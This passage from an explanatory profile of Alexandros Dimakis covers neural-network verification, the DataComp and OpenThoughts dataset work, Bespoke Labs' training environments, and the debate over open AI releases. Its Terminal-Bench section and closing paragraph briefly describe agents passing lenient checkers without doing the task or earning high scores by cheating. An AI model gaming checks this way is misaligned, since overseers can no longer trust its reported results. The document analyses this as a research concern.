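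| Multiplying the layers' constants | under 0.001 s | +213% | 0.16 |
| CLEVER, a statistical estimate | 21 s | −37% | 0.79 (not valid) |

An estimate of the Lipschitz constant that is too high certifies only part of the safe radius, while one that is too low produces a false certificate. The exact values also showed that a standard penalty on large weights raised the Lipschitz constant in their test, although one might expect it to make a network smoother.

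Jordan and Dimakis also proved that no fast method can be reliable on every network. Under a common assumption about hard computational problems, no algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the network's size d can guarantee an estimate within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true value, for any positive constant c. That factor can be very large for a large network. The result concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. Still, LipMIP may take exponential time, and Jordan and Dimakis did not expect it to work on large image classifiers.

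*Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) applies the same kind of analysis to generators, whose Lipschitz constants appear in the compressed-sensing bound.

### Zonotopes and the present scale

To handle larger networks, Jordan and Dimakis computed bounds instead of exact answers. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) improved a technique that encloses all the values each layer can take. Earlier versions used boxes, which treat every neuron separately. If two neurons always rise and fall together, a box still allows one to be high while the other is low, and these impossible combinations weaken the final bound. A zonotope, a many-sided shape with parallel opposite faces, can rule them out. Zonotopes are harder to calculate with, so the team split each one into two-dimensional pieces and merged some at the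 end to tighten the bound.

They ran the method on networks with 5,196 and 6,244 neurons, about a hundred times as many as in the exact work. The basic version took 11 and 8 seconds per image. It gave tighter bounds than the box method it built on, but on one small digit classifier it certified 53% of images in an average of 38 seconds, while the rival β-CROWN certified 73% in 7. β-CROWN also splits hard problems into many easier ones, and Jordan and colleagues doubted that their method would overtake it even if it split problems the same way.

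A successor, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition in 2026. Eleven teams took part (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The test networks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, and a vision transformer. These are far beyond what exact methods could handle in 2019, but the tools cannot necessarily answer every question about a network on the list. A typical question covers one image and one size of change, and all the questions about one set of networks may take at most six hours in total. Ladner and colleagues still call verification an open problem.

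A successful proof covers only the stated network, inputs and property. It does not show that the original answer was correct, and a certificate for small changes in brightness does not apply to a rotated image. The proof also may not hold for the running program, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while computers round them. The 2026 organizers had to tighten their rules for cases so close to the boundary that rounding could determine the answer.

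A language model in open-ended use is harder to certify for reasons besides its size. A user can rephrase a request in countless ways that do not form a small ball around the original wording. A verifier can check a formula such as "the score for 7 stays above the score for 1", but nobody has an equivalent formula for honest advice. When a model works as an agent, its actions change what it reads next, so the inputs to certify are not known in advance.

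## Open datasets and Bespoke Labs

### Fixing the model and changing the data

In their work on damaged images, Dimakis and his students looked for ways to learn from poor data. Since 2023 he has also worked on choosing better data. Machine learning researchers usually keep a dataset fixed and compare models trained on it. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) instead fixed the model, the training code and the amount of computing, and let participants change only the data. If one dataset then produces a better model, the data are very likely the reason.

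The fixed model was CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with the name of each possible category and picks the closest match. Researchers can therefore test it on many tasks without further training.

The team gathered 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They tried to download about 40 billion images and obtained 16.8 billion. They then removed sexual and other unsafe content (about 19% of the pairs) and near copies of test images, and blurred people's faces. They published the images' web addresses and captions, but not the images.

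Participants select a subset of this pool or, in a second track, bring their own data. The team offered four scales so that poorer laboratories could take part. A training run takes four hours on one graphics processor at the smallest scale and 81 hours on 512 processors at the largest. Within each scale, the dataset can be as small as participants like, but the number of training examples, counting repeats, is fixed. At the largest scale, for example, the model goes through a set of 6.4 billion pairs twice, or a set of 3.2 billion four times. The trained model is then evaluated on 38 tests.

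Gadre and colleagues ran more than 300 experiments of their own. Their best dataset came from combining two filters. One kept the 30% of pairs whose image and caption matched best, according to an existing CLIP model from OpenAI. The other kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Only 1.4 billion pairs passed both filters, but a model trained on them classified 79.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly. A model trained on the whole pool reached 72.3%, and OpenAI's model, trained with the same amount of computing, reached 75.5%.

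Testing on ImageNet favors a dataset chosen to resemble ImageNet. The average over all 38 tests also rose, though by less, from 0.621 to 0.663. The recipe still depended partly on closed data, since it scored captions with a model that OpenAI had trained on a private dataset. Small experiments only roughly predicted the results of large ones. At the smallest scale, the winning combination did worse than the caption filter alone, probably because it left just 1.4 million pairs.

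### The same test for language models

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to language models. Its pool holds 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 200 billion web documents, though Dimakis gives 300 trillion on his homepage. Participants train models of fixed sizes, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and score them on 53 tests. The team ran 416 experiments as a starting point. Small models' scores were good predictors of larger models' scores. Across ten ways of preparing the data, the correlation between scores at the smallest scale and at a 7-billion-parameter scale was 0.84.

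The most important step was filtering the documents with fastText, a simple program that sorts text into categories and needs little computing power. The team trained it to tell random web pages from two kinds of clear explanation: AI-written answers to instructions, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. After extracting the text from web pages and removing spam and duplicates, they scored every document with fastText and kept the top 10%. This worked better than asking a language model to judge each page, or ranking pages by how likely others were to link to them.

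The choice of examples of good text made a large difference. On a combined score for 22 tests, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect, using the explanatory texts as examples gave 41.0, while using Wikipedia articles gave 35.7. In a smaller experiment, mixing Wikipedia, books and other respected sources into the filtered data lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9, although the same mixture improved weaker datasets. Human judgments of quality were also a poor guide to which documents would help a model.

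A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the data, with some code and mathematics added, scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with public training data, scored 57%. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66%, but Meta used 6.6 times as much computing and kept its data private. To check whether leaked exam questions explained their result, Li and colleagues removed the overlaps they could find and trained a model again, and its score did not fall.

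The researchers lacked the resources to train models larger than 7 billion parameters or to test every combination of steps. Their models were also weaker at code and mathematics than at general language tasks.

The DataComp paper has 34 authors, and the DataComp-LM paper has 59. Ludwig Schmidt, a computer scientist then at the University of Washington, led DataComp overall, and the paper credits Dimakis with leadership and advising. For DataComp-LM, Dimakis was one of five people in the leadership group and helped write the paper. His collaborators at UT Austin did much of the hands-on work. For example, Georgios Smyrnis led the face blurring for DataComp, and Matt Jordan, who had worked with Dimakis on robustness certificates, helped remove duplicates and filter text for DataComp-LM.

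### Copying a model's reasoning

DataComp-LM was about pretraining, the first and most general stage of training a language model. Dimakis's next data projects dealt with the later stage, post-training, for reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek made those steps visible in its model DeepSeek-R1, so other developers could use them as training examples. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

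In January 2025, Bespoke Labs released a set of 17,000 such examples. The company took the questions and most of the method from Sky-T1, a project by the NovaSky group at Berkeley, but used DeepSeek-R1 to generate the answers. It then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to find and discard wrong answers. The company reported in *Bespoke-Stratos* that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on this set almost matched DeepSeek's distilled model, which was trained on 47 times as many examples.

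The smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, was much less impressive. Bespoke Labs reported that it answered 20% of the questions correctly on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. That was twice the score of the model it started from, but DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 43%.

Bespoke-Stratos grew into OpenThoughts, a project with researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, the University of Washington and other institutions. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, used the DataComp approach to find out which steps in making such a dataset matter. For each variant, they produced 31,600 examples, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They kept the winner and moved on to the next step. In all, they ran more than 1,000 experiments:

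1. Find questions. They tried 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. The best programming source gave an average score of 38.8 and the worst 21.6. Questions written by people had no clear advantage over those written by AI.
2. Combine sources. The two best programming sources together gave 41.3, while the best 16 gave 36.4. Adding variety lowered the quality.
3. Select questions. For programming, GPT-4o-mini rated the difficulty of each question and the team kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, they kept the questions that drew the longest answers from a language model.
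4. Collect answers. The teacher model answered each question 16 times. This worked about as well as using more questions, and it made a large dataset possible with fewer good questions.
5. Remove bad answers. No method helped enough to justify throwing data away. In mathematics, asking a GPT model to verify the answers gave 40.0, while discarding answers at random gave 41.6. The final recipe skips this step.
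6. Choose the teacher. Examples from QwQ-32B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, worked better than examples from DeepSeek-R1, by 1.9 points when it taught programming and 2.6 when it taught mathematics. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was the stronger model on most tests, in one case by 23 points.

The fifth result is surprising because one would expect wrong answers to teach bad habits. *Style over Substance* (2025) offers a possible explanation. Its experiments showed that training a model on reasoning written to end in a wrong answer still greatly improved the model's reasoning. The student model seems to learn largely how to work through a problem, such as by setting out and checking steps, and it can learn that from a failed attempt.

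The team used the recipe to build a dataset of 1.2 million examples, about 70% of them mathematics. Guha and colleagues compared the model trained on it, OpenThinker3, with its predecessors and with DeepSeek's distilled model. All the models have 7 billion parameters, and the scores are percentages.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
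|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThinker2 | 1 million | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.2 million | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | 38.0 | 33.2 | 48.7 |

The team had used the science and programming tests to choose the recipe, which may have inflated the scores in those two columns. They did not use the 2025 AIME until the end, so the gain there is better evidence. The model scored lower than DeepSeek's, 10.2% to 12.4%, on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

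These scores are now out of date. As of December 2026, the best models with open weights, which anyone can download, come from Chinese developers and trail the strongest closed models by some months. Models with open weights do not necessarily come with open training data, and OpenThoughts was an attempt to supply such data.

It did so only in part, because the examples depend on a stronger teacher model. Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated the answers, and the student began as another Alibaba model, Qwen2.5. Anyone can inspect the 1.2 million examples and repeat the training, but they cannot trace how the teacher learned to reason. The method requires that someone has already released a strong reasoning model to distill. Guha and colleagues left open whether a student trained this way eventually overtakes its teacher. They also did not study reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial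 and error instead of imitation.

Dimakis had a larger part in this project than in the earlier ones. He and Schmidt share last authorship on the 50-author paper. He was one of four people who coordinated the work, and he also advised the team and helped write the paper. UT Austin's Vista cluster provided some of the computing.

### What Bespoke Labs sells

Dimakis founded Bespoke Labs in 2024 with Mahesh Sathiamoorthy, his co-author on the storage code for Facebook. Dimakis is chief scientist and Sathiamoorthy is chief executive. Sathiamoorthy had worked on recommendation systems at Google, according to AI Engineer's *Mahesh Sathiamoorthy*. The company is in Mountain View, California, and had about 40 employees in mid-2026.

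Bespoke Labs' main business is now reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces where an AI agent attempts tasks and receives an automatic score. Training then makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. The company's environments imitate whole companies, with large codebases, server logs, support tickets, email and Slack conversations (The Next Web's *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to build the training grounds*). An agent might have to combine information from several of these sources to finish a task. Human experts help design the tasks, and software turns them into environments that run in isolation from real systems.

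Terminal-Bench is a public test for agents that work by typing commands into a computer. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the four parts of each task: a written instruction, a self-contained copy of the necessary software, a program that checks the result, and a sample solution that proves the task is possible. The 89 tasks include compiling code, training models and configuring systems. If the checking program is too lenient, an agent can pass without doing the job, and an agent trained on that task would learn to do so.

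Tasks in tests of this kind also often differ from developers' real work, according to *TerminalWorld* (2026), so a high score may not mean that an agent can handle routine work. Bespoke Labs considers the quality of environments an unsolved problem and wants to predict whether an environment will improve a model before anyone pays for the training. DataComp-LM used small models to do something similar for text, but a simulated company is much harder to test cheaply.

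Bespoke Labs' customers are leading AI laboratories, newer AI companies and large businesses. Wing VC, the company's main investor, writes in *Investing in Bespoke Labs* (2026) that contracts with the leading laboratories bring in most of the revenue. In July 2026, Bespoke Labs announced that it had raised $40 million in two rounds, a Series A and an earlier round of $8.25 million. SiliconANGLE's *AI post-training startup Bespoke Labs raises $40M in funding* (2026) puts the Series A at $31.75 million, while Wing VC puts it at $31.3 million. The investors include Google's Jeff Dean and individual employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

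Bespoke Labs argues that agents are unreliable mainly because they lack realistic environments to practice in. Its announcement includes no test results to support this, and The Next Web calls it an open question whether better environments matter more than bigger models.

### Terminal-Bench and GEPA

Bespoke Labs lists Terminal-Bench and a tool called GEPA among its work, but both were group projects led by others. Mike Merrill, who was at Stanford when he worked on OpenThoughts, is first author on the Terminal-Bench paper. Bespoke Labs describes itself as a core contributor.

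*GEPA* (2025) describes a way to improve an AI system by rewriting its prompts, the instructions it receives, without changing the model itself. The program runs the system on a few tasks and has a language model read the record, including the reasoning and any error messages. It then describes what went wrong and proposes a better prompt. GEPA tests the new prompt, keeps several prompts that do well on different tasks and combines their lessons. Lakshya Agrawal is the first of the paper's 17 authors and Dimakis is the thirteenth, though press reports have called GEPA an in-house product or a Bespoke Labs release.

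Ordinary reinforcement learning reduces each attempt to a score, so it often needs thousands of attempts. GEPA can learn from a handful of attempts because a written record contains far more information than a score. In the team's tests, it scored higher than a standard reinforcement learning method that used 24,000 attempts, and it beat the best previous prompt optimizer by more than 10%. Bespoke Labs uses GEPA to tune customers' agents.

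### Small models

In January 2025, Dimakis also argued publicly for using small, specialized models instead of a single large one for every task. Several of Bespoke Labs' products follow this idea. Bespoke-MiniCheck checks whether statements are factual. *Bespoke-MiniChart-7B* answers questions about charts. To train it, the company collected 40,000 real images, because existing datasets relied on formulaic questions that needed little reasoning. For the finance company Credit Karma, Bespoke Labs worked on a customized recommendation model that uses structured tags to avoid inventing financial details.

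Small specialized models complement large general models more than they replace them. A small model is cheaper to run and easier to test on its single task, but the OpenThoughts experiments suggest that it still needs a larger model to learn from. Bespoke Labs also earns most of its money by helping to train large general models.

### Openness as a safety policy

Dimakis made his clearest statement on safety at the launch of the Center for Generative AI in January 2024. In UT Austin's announcement, he called open-source models, open datasets and peer-reviewed research "the safest way to drive the upcoming AI revolution". He added that universities were especially well placed to shape this work. He did not develop his argument about safety.

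His data projects suggest what the argument for open data might be. Li and colleagues could check for leaked exam questions only because they had the training data. Gadre and colleagues could look for demographic biases in their models and trace some of them to particular sources. Outsiders can repeat both checks, which they can't do when a developer keeps the data secret.

The strongest objection is that nobody can recall a released model. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers, it can fix the model or switch it off. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep using the flawed version or retrain it to remove its safeguards. Peer review may reveal the problem but cannot undo the release. Developers also cannot prove in advance that a release is safe, because robustness certificates cover only narrow properties. Published data raise a similar problem.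 DataComp is a partial exception because it lists the web addresses of images, so new users cannot download an image its owner has deleted, though old copies survive.

This objection has little force against OpenThinker3, whose teacher was already public and more capable, but it is much stronger against a model that can do serious harm and has no public equal. Open data is also easier to defend than open weights, since a dataset cannot carry out an attack on its own, and training a powerful model on it takes a lot of computing power.

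Selling private environments to closed laboratories fits poorly with the 2024 statement. The company says it works in the open with other researchers, and OpenThoughts supports this. But Bespoke Labs also calls the environment "the only important component that is not going to be democratized", and its business depends on that being true. Wing VC more bluntly describes the public research as the company's "front door", with its competitive advantage behind it.

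One can defend the arrangement by arguing that the laboratories would train agents anyway, and that better environments could make those agents more reliable. Sales may also help pay for open research. But outsiders cannot examine a private environment to see which behavior it rewards, or whether an agent could earn a high score by cheating. They have to trust the seller and the laboratory, as they do with any model whose training data are secret.
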